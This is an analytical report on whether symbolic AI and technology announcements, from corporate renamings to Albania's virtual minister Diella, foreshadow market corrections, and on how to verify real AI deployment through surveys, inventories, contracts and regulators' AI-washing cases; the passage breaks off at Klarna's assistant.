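Lamont still sees some information in such episodes. In 1999, enthusiasm for obscure internet shares was a clue that investors might also be overpaying for Cisco, a large, profitable maker of network equipment. Lamont treats name changes as a minor, noisy symptom and gives more weight to signs such as valuations and the total value of new shares companies sell. Shortly after the Allbirds announcement, Lamont doubted the market was in a bubble because companies' share sales had not yet changed.

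Li's finding about share sales suggests one way that talk about AI could affect a whole sector. If many companies talk up AI to sell shares at high prices, the supply of shares grows, and there may eventually be too few buyers. But a forecaster would then do better to measure share sales directly.

The blockchain companies whose shares gave back their announcement gains also seem to differ from those most exposed to a fall in the sector. Cheng and colleagues found that after the filings, shares in Existing companies, which had genuine projects, moved with Bitcoin more than shares in Speculative companies did. The Existing companies therefore stood to lose more if Bitcoin fell, while the Speculative companies had usually lost most of their gain already.

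Some companies that switch to a new technology do change their business. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and became a supplier of computing power for AI. Kitco's *US companies that jumped ship to tech, AI businesses over the years* (2026) reports that the company went public at a valuation of $23 billion and that its shares gained over 85 percent in 2025 and another 64 percent by mid-April 2026. A forecaster who counted every such switch as a sign of excess would have included CoreWeave, even though it does supply the AI boom.

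### Announcements on the calendar

The table sets the timing of empty announcements in three booms against each sector's peak.

| Boom | Peak | Cosmetic or speculative announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Nasdaq index, 10 March 2000 | Companies added ".com" in large numbers in 1998 and 1999; additions fell and removals rose after the crash |
| Blockchain | Bitcoin, December 2017 | Speculative first filings surged in the last quarter of 2017 |
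| AI | Not yet established | Name changes: 4 in 2023, 7 in 2024, 17 in 2025, and 5 in 2026 by late April |

The internet boom offers the best evidence that these announcements come before a correction, but the lead time was long and imprecise. A forecaster who treated the 1998 renamings as the signal would have been 15 to 26 months early, so some warnings would have missed a 24-month deadline. A decline in the fashion might have been a better-timed signal. On 11 February 2000, *Dot-Com or Not-com?* (Parker, 2000) reported that start-ups were considering dropping ".com" because people had begun to associate it with flimsy companies and tasteless advertising. The Nasdaq peaked four weeks later and then fell 34 percent in five weeks, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles. However, one news story is weak evidence, and the published summaries of the renaming studies don't give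 monthly counts that could confirm the decline.

Blockchain filings appear to be a coincident or slightly late indicator. Cheng and colleagues describe them as moving with the price of Bitcoin after a small lag. Their chart is quarterly, so it doesn't show whether filings in October and November came early enough to serve as a warning. The size of the share-price reaction is no better as an early signal, because investors reacted more strongly when Bitcoin had been performing well.

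No published study appears to have compared the number of empty AI announcements with a peak in the sector's share prices. The available counts make it possible that such announcements rise before share prices peak. AI name changes more than doubled in 2025, and the five found by late April 2026 suggest roughly the same pace. Lamont knew of no spectacular price jumps after the earlier changes, so Allbirds and Myseum, both in April, were the first clear cases of investors rewarding one. The Nasdaq's correction came about seven months later, in November, but nobody has published a count for the months in between. Several of the renamed companies had previously named themselves after the metaverse or digital collectibles, which suggests that some small companies follow every fashion, whether or not a crash is near.

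*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined a larger sample of 26,279 passages about AI in regulatory filings by members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Karasan counted a passage as operational only if it described a specific use of AI that the company already had in place. A language model sorted the passages, and Karasan corrected its totals using a sample of 1,000 that a person had checked.

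In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while passages about operational use stayed at about 9 before rising to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. By Karasan's figures, other passages about AI roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to between 240 and 280 per 100 filings. Many of these are risk warnings or general remarks, so not all of them are symbolic adoption. But an investor who took the 2023 surge in vague talk as a sign that prices had peaked would have sold just before reports of real use began to rise.

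Share prices may also affect how much firms talk about a technology. Mirova, an investment firm, summarises a study of generative AI in which unusual share returns predicted more AI talk later, though the link disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between companies. Similarly, Rau found that mutual funds change their names in waves to match whichever investment style has recently earned high returns. The renamed funds attract about 30 percent more money over the next year but perform no better.

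Fund name changes could help estimate the missing base rate, because investment styles go in and out of fashion more often than technologies do. A researcher could list every wave of renaming and count how many were followed by a fall in that style within 24 months.

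## Governments that adopted a technology symbolically, and what followed

Researchers can run event studies on companies because hundreds of them make similar announcements and each has a share price. Governments make far fewer announcements that anyone abroad notices, and nobody keeps a list of them. There seems to be no published study that tests whether political technology announcements predict corrections, so the only evidence is individual cases. These can show whether the dates support the popular examples, but there are too few to estimate reliably how often such announcements precede corrections.

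### Albania's virtual minister

Diella was already in use before it became a minister. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it and launched it as a chatbot in January 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). It answered questions on e-Albania, the government's portal for public services. Semini (2025) reports in *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that it had helped users with about a million enquiries and documents by September 2025.

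On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet as minister for public procurement, meaning state purchases from private firms. Rama, who had just won a fourth term, promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The firm understood Diella's job to be assessing every bid independently. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) described a minister in charge of all procurement contracts and immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism.

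On 15 September the president approved a cabinet of 16 members that did not include Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so Diella never legally became a minister.

Three days later Diella gave a three-minute speech to parliament from two large screens. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created "a second center of attention", so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy. If Fuga is right, the timing of the announcement depended on Albania's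 election calendar and is weak evidence about the state of the AI boom.

By 16 October, DW considered the initial hype over. Rama revived it later that month at the Berlin Global Dialogue, a conference of political and business leaders, by announcing that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children. Each would assist one member of parliament by following debates, keeping a record and suggesting how to respond, according to a transcript from the Albanian Council of Ministers. The Tribune's *Meet Diella, the Albanian AI minister* says the assistants were for members of Rama's own Socialist Party, which would explain why there were only 83 for a parliament of 140 seats. Outlets such as Euronews (2025) carried the story abroad, and The Tribune reports that one post about it on X drew almost three million views, more than the population of Albania.

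Rama also said in Berlin that AI tools were already doing much of the work of bringing more than 4,000 EU laws and bylaws into Albania's legal system, which the country must do to join the European Union. He said the tools' accuracy had risen from about 85 percent to more than 98 percent. These are the government's own figures, but if they are roughly right, Albania's most useful government AI project received the least attention.

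The other project was an AI procurement system, which Rama hoped to have by the end of 2026, "with the last step, of course, sealed by people". This plan came within two months of the original announcement and was more modest than an AI that judged tenders independently. Rama gave no date for the 83 assistants.

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority (Tirana Times), so the case reached close to Rama. By August 2026, according to IntelliNews, the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets and charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors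 consider a central figure, Tirana Times (2026) reported. The suspect tenders do not include the development of Diella, so the investigation is a reason to doubt the agency that runs the system but doesn't show that the avatar was part of a fraud.

Diella is also the subject of a lawsuit over its face and voice, which belong to the actor Anila Bisha. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, reports that Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed their use in the chatbot for one year. Bisha learned of the ministerial role from the live presentation of the cabinet, and is seeking €1 million in damages. The government says the claim has no basis. In February 2026, while the case was before the court, Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, against more than 1,500 other submissions. An IT expert told Shehu there was still no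 public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

### When AI procurement was supposed to begin

In autumn 2026 Albanian ministers were still announcing the start of AI use in procurement, and two official statements seem to give different years. In September the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, spoke at the signing of an agreement with UNOPS, a United Nations agency that helps governments with procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the government's press release, gives the target as the autumn "of next year", which would be 2027. But on 7 October Ibrahimaj told reporters that the government expected to start "within the autumn of this year", as quoted directly in Koha Jonë's *Ibrahimaj* (2026).

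The October statement is better evidence than the September date, which is a paraphrase, because it is in the minister's own words. The headline of the September release gives only "next autumn", which in September could mean the season about to begin. Whoever wrote the release most likely misread that phrase and gave the wrong year. Ibrahimaj also said in October that the details were in their final stages, which would be odd if the start were a year away. The official target was therefore autumn 2026.

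It is less clear what was supposed to start, because Ibrahimaj spoke of beginning "the procedures for using" AI, which could mean much less than an AI system checking real tenders. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) confirms that Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November. According to the speech text in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government was "ready to begin" building the new electronic system. It would gather information about each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms would no longer have to collect documents before bidding. Diella was still being prepared for its part in the process.

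The agency's summary of the speech adds that humans will still make the decisions. This is consistent with what Rama said in Berlin, but not with every headline. 24 Orë's *Rama*, also from November, described the aim as a procurement process run "entirely" through AI. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

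With six weeks of 2026 left, construction was only about to begin on the system that Rama had hoped to have by the end of the year. The chatbot has been deployed, but the AI procurement minister is still symbolic 14 months after the announcement.

Rama's speech also included procurement figures from before any use of AI, which could help outsiders judge the system later. Contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without competition, fell from 31 percent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 percent in the European Union. The new system will have to improve on these results to be credited with cleaner tenders.

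### Ten announcements compared

The cases in the table meet four conditions. First, a national government, its leader or a capital city endorsed or adopted a particular technology on a known date. Second, the announcement made news abroad. Third, the announcement promised a use or status that was not yet routine. Fourth, the technology had share prices, sales or funding that we could use to date a correction without relying on press coverage. These conditions exclude vague examples, but the sample isn't random, because we couldn't select announcements that had been forgotten.

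A correction here means a fall of at least half within three years, and its date is the date of the peak. A case scores "yes" if the peak came after the announcement and inside the window, "no" if there was no such peak, and "late" if the boom had already peaked.

| Announcement | Attention peak | Price, sales or funding peak | Later outcome | Correction within 1 / 2 / 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
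| Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, April 1982 | Mid-1980s | Sales of specialised AI computers, about 1986 | That market collapsed from 1987; the project ended in 1992 short of its goals | No / no / yes, narrowly |
| US plan for a national information infrastructure, September 1993 | Mid-1990s for "information superhighway", later for the internet | Nasdaq, March 2000 | The index fell 78 percent, but the internet spread everywhere | No / no / no |
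| George W. Bush's hydrogen initiative, January 2003 | Early 2000s | Fuel-cell shares, 2000; federal funding, about 2008 | Hydrogen cars remained rare | Late / late / late |
| Barack Obama's praise of 3D printing, February 2013 | About 2013, by Gartner's placement | Shares in 3D Systems, January 2014 | The shares lost about 90 percent in two years | Yes / yes / yes |
| The United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, October 2017 | No clear peak within five years | Nasdaq, November 2021 | The index fell 36 percent, short of the threshold | No / no / no |
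| Saudi citizenship for the robot Sophia, October 2017 | Late 2017 for Sophia itself | As above | As above | No / no / no |
| El Salvador's adoption of Bitcoin, June 2021 | First half of 2021 | Bitcoin, November 2021 | The price fell 77 percent; businesses no longer have to accept it | Yes / yes / yes |
| Seoul's metaverse plan, November 2021 | Around the turn of 2022 | Decentraland's token, November 2021 | The token lost over 90 percent; the city closed its platform in 2024 | Yes / yes / yes |
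| The UK's plan for a Royal Mint NFT, April 2022 | January 2022 | NFT trading, January 2022 | The government dropped the plan in 2023 | Late / late / undecided |
| Albania's virtual minister, September 2025 | September and October 2025 | Not yet established | AI procurement not yet in use | Undecided |

El Salvador fits the popular claim best. President Nayib Bukele told a Bitcoin conference in Miami about his plan to adopt the currency, the law took effect on 7 September 2021, and Bitcoin's price peaked nine weeks later at about $69,000. The adoption was also largely symbolic, judging by how little people used Bitcoin. In early 2022 Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* Many Salvadorans had downloaded the government's payment app to collect a $30 bonus, but more than 60 percent of them made no transactions after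 spending it. About a fifth of firms accepted Bitcoin.

The timing is less impressive than it looks, because Bitcoin crashes so often. If crashes like the eight that Li and colleagues counted between 2013 and 2021 begin at random, at a rate of r = 8/9 a year, the chance that at least one begins within t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

That gives 59 percent for one year and 83 percent for two. A president who made the announcement on a random date would probably also have appeared to identify the peak.

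Seoul published its metaverse plan six days after Facebook renamed itself Meta. The token of Decentraland, one of the best-known virtual worlds, peaked about three weeks later. The city didn't open its own virtual world until January 2023, after the crash, and closed it the following year. Governments build slowly, so one that announces a project near a peak is likely to deliver it after the public has lost interest.

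The American case of 3D printing is less symbolic. In the State of the Union address, Obama said the technology had "the potential to revolutionize the way we make almost everything" and pointed to a federally funded research institute in Ohio that still exists. Shares in 3D Systems, a leading printer maker, roughly doubled over the next 11 months and then crashed. Someone who sold on the night of the speech missed the doubling but did far better than someone who held until 2016.

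### Announcements that came too late or far too early

Britain's Treasury announced in April 2022 that the Royal Mint would issue an NFT, a digital collectible recorded on a blockchain, by that summer. Trading in NFTs had already peaked in January, and by September it had fallen by more than 90 percent. The government seems to have adopted the technology as interest was fading, which supports the theory that politicians follow public attention. Investors couldn't have used the announcement as a warning, because trading had begun to fall three months earlier.

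George W. Bush announced his hydrogen initiative after investors had lost much of their enthusiasm for fuel cells. In January 2003 he proposed $1.2 billion of research so that a child born that day might have a hydrogen car as a first car. Shares in Ballard Power, the best-known fuel-cell company, had peaked in 2000 and had already lost about nine-tenths of their value. Federal funding peaked around 2008, about eight years after Ballard's shares, and the Obama administration proposed deep cuts in 2009.

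Japan's Fifth Generation project came early in the AI boom and created much of the attention that followed. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry planned to spend ten years developing computers that could reason from stored knowledge. The United States and Britain responded with large programmes of their own, and the AI industry grew for about four more years. The market for specialised AI computers then collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. An investor who took the announcement as a sign that the market had peaked would have missed most of the boom.

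The Nasdaq rose more than sixfold after the Clinton administration published its plan, in September 1993, for a network that would connect homes, schools, hospitals and businesses. The index peaked in March 2000, and even at the bottom of the crash, in October 2002, it was about 50% higher than when the plan came out. Few people had used the web in September 1993, and a sceptic could easily have dismissed the "information superhighway" as a politician's slogan.

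In October 2017, the United Arab Emirates appointed Omar Al Olama, then 27, as the world's first minister for AI, and six days later Saudi Arabia declared Sophia, a humanoid robot made by a Hong Kong company, a citizen. Sophia's citizenship was as pure a publicity stunt as any case in the table, but AI was far from its peak. The Nasdaq did not halve in the five years after either announcement, and OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks after those five-year windows closed, in November 2022.

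These dates also seem to give mixed support to the theory that political announcements lag public attention. Attention to NFTs had peaked before Britain's announcement, and attention to Bitcoin had probably peaked before El Salvador's. But in Japan, and in the American internet programme, the government acted well before most of the public took an interest.

### Changing the window and the yardstick

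The number of successful warnings hardly depends on the window.

| Window | Correction followed | No correction, or too late | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 years | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 years | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Excluding undecided cases, precision rises from 33 percent with a window of one or two years to 50 percent with a window of five. Part of the increase comes from a success in Japan, which depends on dating the peak of a small industry to 1986. The rest comes from excluding the British case, which is undecided because its five-year window stays open until April 2027.

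A longer window also makes it easier to be right by luck. Suppose a technology's price halves at random, once every ten years on average. Under the formula above, the chance that a halving begins is 10 percent within one year, 18 percent within two years and 39 percent within five years. The announcements' precision would have to beat base rates like these, but the right base rate for each technology is unknown, and it is especially hard to estimate for something as new as NFTs.

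The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions. Even if the nine decided cases were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 70 percent. They aren't independent, because El Salvador, Seoul and Britain all belong to the crypto and metaverse boom of 2021, and prices across that boom fell as interest rates rose in 2022. The two 2017 announcements also concern the same technology. Counting each boom once leaves six cases, of which two had a correction within two years and three within five.

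The results depend much more on the choice of yardstick than on the window. Meta's shares peaked in September 2021, before Seoul's announcement, so using them instead of Decentraland's token turns Seoul from a success into a late signal. The minimum price of a Bored Ape, the most famous type of NFT, peaked about four weeks after Britain's announcement, so using that price would turn Britain's case into a success. Nvidia's shares fell 56 percent between October and December 2018, mainly because cryptocurrency miners stopped buying its chips. If we used those shares, both announcements of October 2017 would count as correct signals of a correction within a year, although the fall had little to do with AI.

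Two of the nine decided announcements preceded a correction within a year under the least favourable of these choices, and six did under the most favourable. Someone could therefore make the claim appear true or false by selecting among these choices, even with accurate prices.

The result also depends on how large a fall counts as a correction. The Nasdaq fell 24 percent in late 2018, so a threshold of 20 percent would make both 2017 announcements successful predictions within a year.

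Counting only the emptiest announcements doesn't seem to help either. Britain's NFT and Sophia's citizenship changed almost nothing, and neither came before a correction on the main yardsticks, whereas Obama's endorsement had a real institute behind it and came less than a year before a crash. The cases are a better guide to what happens to the government's own project. Seoul closed its platform, Britain never issued its NFT, and in 2025 El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept Bitcoin as part of a deal with the International Monetary Fund. A forecaster might reasonably doubt that Albania will get 83 parliamentary assistants, but that wouldn't help them predict AI share prices.

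### How cases come to be remembered

People tend to decide whether an announcement was hype after they know how the technology turned out. The 1993 internet programme rarely appears in lists of political hype because the internet succeeded. If the internet had remained a tool for universities, the programme would now look like a government falling for a fad. Sophia's citizenship is remembered as a joke about AI hype, but few people recall it as a false alarm, because hardly anyone at the time wrote down a prediction that could later prove wrong.

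How a case looks can also depend on when it is judged. In late 2022, El Salvador seemed to have adopted Bitcoin just before a crash. But on 17 November 2026, the price ticker on 24 Orë showed Bitcoin at about $65,000, up from about $36,000 when Bukele made the announcement. The case still counts as a success in the table because the correction happened, but an investor who avoided Bitcoin permanently because of the announcement would have missed a large gain.

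The judges in Dubai gave Diella a prize, but other accounts already link it to corruption. In December 2025 a network of sites that includes Pravda Albania ran a satirical article as real news, saying the minister had been arrested for taking bribes in cryptocurrency. Days later the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated the story to Vladimir Putin as proof of the dangers of AI, according to Tirana Times. The following month Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money, although the tenders under suspicion do not include its development.

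If AI shares halve before September 2027, commentators will call Diella, Albania's "pregnant" AI minister, a warning sign, and few will check whether a similar fall followed the publicity around Sophia. If shares don't halve, Diella may be remembered as a curiosity or, if the procurement system works, as an early experiment that people laughed at. Researchers could guard against such hindsight by keeping a public register of these announcements, recording each one on the day it is made, along with the measure and deadline for judging it. The register would include Albania's announcement, entered on 11 September 2025, and every less amusing one that other governments made that month.

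## How to tell deployment from announcement

A register of announcements would need a way to decide, months later, whether each system is in use. Surveys, official inventories, contracts, job advertisements, payment records and usage logs can all help, but they measure different things. Three good surveys estimated AI adoption in the American economy at 18, 41 and 78 percent for the last months of 2025.

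### The Census Bureau's business survey

The longest frequent series on business AI use comes from the US Census Bureau, which divides a sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys one group every two weeks. In September 2023, it began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

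In November 2025 the Bureau changed the last phrase of its question to "in any of its business functions", and measured adoption jumped to 17 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording. Firms could now count AI in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question missed. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, about 21 percent use it in production and 35 percent in marketing and sales.

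The Bureau changed the wording again from 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The figures below from November 2025 onwards come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census releases by the consultant Kent Applied.

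| Two weeks ending | Businesses using AI | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7% | Producing goods or services |
| Late 2025 | About 10% | Producing goods or services |
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% | Any business function |
| 5 April 2026 | 19.8% | Any business function |
| 28 June 2026 | 21.7% | Any business function |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | Any business function |
| 18 October 2026 | 24.2% | "Super Intelligence" |
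| 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | "Super Intelligence" |

The newest wording seems to have made little difference. The 0.4-point dip in October was smaller than some ordinary movements, such as the fall from 18.9 to 17.5 percent between late January and early February 2026.

An earlier dip misled more people into thinking that big companies were giving up on AI. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo charted the Census figures for companies with at least 250 employees, which had fallen from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent. Under the broader wording, the figure for the same group rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. The two series can't be joined, but eight months of growth make a lasting retreat unlikely. The Bureau had also started a new sample on 14 July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so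 part of the dip may have come from asking different companies.

The survey also doesn't measure how heavily a business uses AI. A firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that uses AI throughout its operations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a poster by Census researchers (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), reports that 57 percent of firms using AI apply it in only one to three business functions. About one business in ten answered that round of the survey.

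Much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent comes from what researchers count. Suppose there are ten firms with 1,000 employees between them. Nine have ten employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees, 300 of whom use AI. Adoption is 10 percent if researchers count firms, 30 percent if they count people who use AI, and 91 percent if they count people whose employer uses it.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys that measure adoption differently. In the Census survey, 18 percent of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 percent used generative AI for work. According to senior executives, 78 percent of the labour force works for an employer that has adopted AI, but executives may feel pressure to report that they use it. Only 12 percent of workers used generative AI at work every day.

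### What a stated intention is worth

The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, so researchers can compare the predictions with later use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that the average prediction came within 2 percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. That error is small when 20 percent of firms use AI, but it was large in 2023, when about 4 percent did.

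The errors have also changed direction. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, the working paper by Highfill and Samuels behind those results, found that adoption was at first slower than businesses expected, then faster, then close to expectations. TechInformed gives figures from the paper. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were.

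More recently, businesses have underestimated how widely they would adopt AI. Bonney and colleagues reported that firms expected adoption to reach about 22 percent by autumn 2026, and it was 24.6 percent by early October. Firms' six-month plans therefore predict adoption across the whole economy fairly well, at least for a technology that many firms have already tried.

Plans to deploy AI agents cover a longer period and start from a lower base. In October 2026 Gartner reported that 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to do so within two years. Deployment would have to grow by 88 percent a year to reach 60 percent in that time. By comparison, the Census measure of AI use grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. If organisations achieve about the same fraction of their expected growth as businesses did in 2023, agent deployment will reach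 roughly 40 percent.

Even the 17 percent figure may overstate deployment. Gartner's article does not give the sample or the wording of the question, so one department's use of an agent might count as deployment by the whole organisation. Gartner also forecasts many cancellations by the end of 2027, which is another reason to expect some of the planned deployments to fail.

### Government inventories and registers

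American federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses. These lists are more useful than a survey because each entry describes a particular system. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Among the uses for which agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent were still pilots or had not reached deployment.

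The reported growth rate depends on the 2024 total used. Brookings found a 69 percent increase over 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported a 105 percent increase, using a 2024 total of 1,757. The lower total may come from an earlier version of the 2024 list.

Changes in reporting rules can also look like new deployment. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had begun to list research projects that it previously left out. NASA's 407 extra entries make up more than a quarter of the government-wide increase. About 9 percent of the entries on the government's 2025 list were systems that agencies had already retired.

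The Small Business Administration is an extreme case of how counting listed AI uses can overstate deployment. The agency gave auditors an internal list of 21 uses, but officials said all 21 were decommissioned, paused or never deployed as of March 2025, FedScoop reported.

Inventories can also understate deployment. The American tax agency had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, but outsiders could see fewer than half of them because 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office.

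British departments publish algorithmic transparency records, which became mandatory for central government in 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a minister explained that the records cover tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. Each record describes what a tool does and why the department uses it, so it's good evidence that the tool exists. But an internal assistant that helps officials write emails may never appear in the records.

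The number of British algorithmic transparency records grew quickly, from 59 in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) to 125 (OECD, *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*) and later 136, from 73 public bodies (Tesseract Academy, *Algorithmic transparency corpus*). But departments had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March of that year. Much of the growth therefore reflects departments catching up on paperwork, and some of the tools may be years old.

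Audit offices can ask about things that a register doesn't record. The National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* describes a survey in which British public bodies did not yet use AI widely, but 70 percent were piloting or planning it. The office's later guide warns public bodies not to assume that time saved by AI will become savings for the whole organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*. However, auditors and the organisations they audit are slow. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the British technology department postponed most of its deadlines for carrying out a parliamentary committee's recommendations on AI to autumn 2026 or later.

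### Contracts, job advertisements, payments and usage logs

A signed contract is harder to fake than a press release, and most fully deployed federal AI systems have one. Brookings found that contractors helped build 72 percent of these systems. A contract can still mislead readers who mistake its maximum value for the amount spent.

Budgets are less informative because, although a line in the budget is good evidence for a project, a missing line is only weak evidence against it. American agencies begin preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year, so a new AI system may have to draw on money set aside for something else. UK Parliament's *Government services* reports that British departments don't have to work out detailed costs for individual services.

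Job advertisements measure whether an organisation is building its own expertise. Just under 3 percent of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The share reached about 8 percent in 2024, then fell in 2025 as the government cut its workforce. AI uses on the inventories rose by 69 percent in 2025, so a forecaster who relied on job advertisements would have got the direction of deployment wrong. Like the résumés Li used, job advertisements miss AI that an organisation buys from a supplier.

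Payment data don't depend on people reporting what they do. Ramp (2026), which provides company cards and payment software, tracks how many of its business customers pay for AI. Its data miss free tools and AI built into other software, and its customers are not a random sample of firms. Ramp also defended the Census Bureau's broader question, arguing that using AI in hiring or accounting is real use. A Census economist who opposed switching to it told Ramp that the change meant starting again and losing the trend since 2023.

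AI companies have the most detailed records of use, because they can count every request. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI staff and academic economists, found that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July of that year. Roughly seven in ten messages on the consumer plans were unrelated to work. These figures show that people use the product, but they cover only one supplier, which chooses what to publish, and they don't show whether a particular ministry is using the system.

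### When regulators check the claim

Regulators can demand internal records, so their cases against AI washing (overstating a company's use of AI) are unusually good evidence. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its first two such cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed for several years that it fed clients' personal data into AI that predicted share prices, but the SEC found it had never built that capability. Global Predictions called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser but could not support the claim. The two firms paid $400,000 in total without admitting or denying the findings.

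In later cases, people were secretly doing the work. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants, had claimed that the product removed the need for human order-takers. Humans had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Because Presto did have a product in real restaurants, confirming that the system existed would not have revealed the problem. Someone checking the claim would have needed to know the share of orders the system handled without human help.

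Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed purchases when contract workers did it by hand. Prosecutors said the true automation rate was effectively zero. The Federal Trade Commission has brought its own cases, including one in 2024 against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

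The number of such cases is a lagging indicator. Delphia began making its claims in 2019 and paid its penalty five years later. Presto made its statements from 2021 to 2023, and the SEC issued its order in 2025. A forecaster who waited for regulators to expose empty announcements would learn about them well after investors had turned their attention elsewhere.

Shareholder lawsuits also tend to come late, because investors usually sue after a share price has dropped. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that tracks these lawsuits with Stanford Law School, counted 7 American class actions about AI claims in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. More lawsuits after the November 2026 fall in share prices would be a result of that fall and would not prove that AI washing had increased.

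### A test for any announcement

The weaknesses of each instrument suggest a test that uses several of them, in this order:

1. **Named system.** Find the product's name, its supplier, and what it did before the announcement. An "AI strategy" without a system fails here.
2. **Legal authority.** Find the law, licence or contract that allows the system to do the job, and who is responsible for its mistakes.
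3. **Budget line.** Look for money that someone has signed for, such as a contract, loan or appropriation.
4. **Users and volume.** Find how many real cases the system handles each month, and how many of the people with access used it.
5. **Share of decisions affected.** Divide those cases by all cases of the same kind, and find out how often a person changed the result.
6. **Independent evaluation.** Look for results from an auditor, regulator or researcher whom the promoter doesn't control.
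7. **Checks after 6, 12 and 24 months.** Fix the dates on the day of the announcement, repeat the earlier steps, and record the answer even if it is "no evidence found".

The fourth step determines whether a system counts as deployed. A pilot can have a name, a legal basis and a budget without handling any routine cases. The fifth step distinguishes a system that matters from one that is used in only a small part of the organisation.

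### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish company that offers instalment payments, made unusually specific claims in a press release of 27 February 2024. It said an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. It also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved problems in less than two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year.

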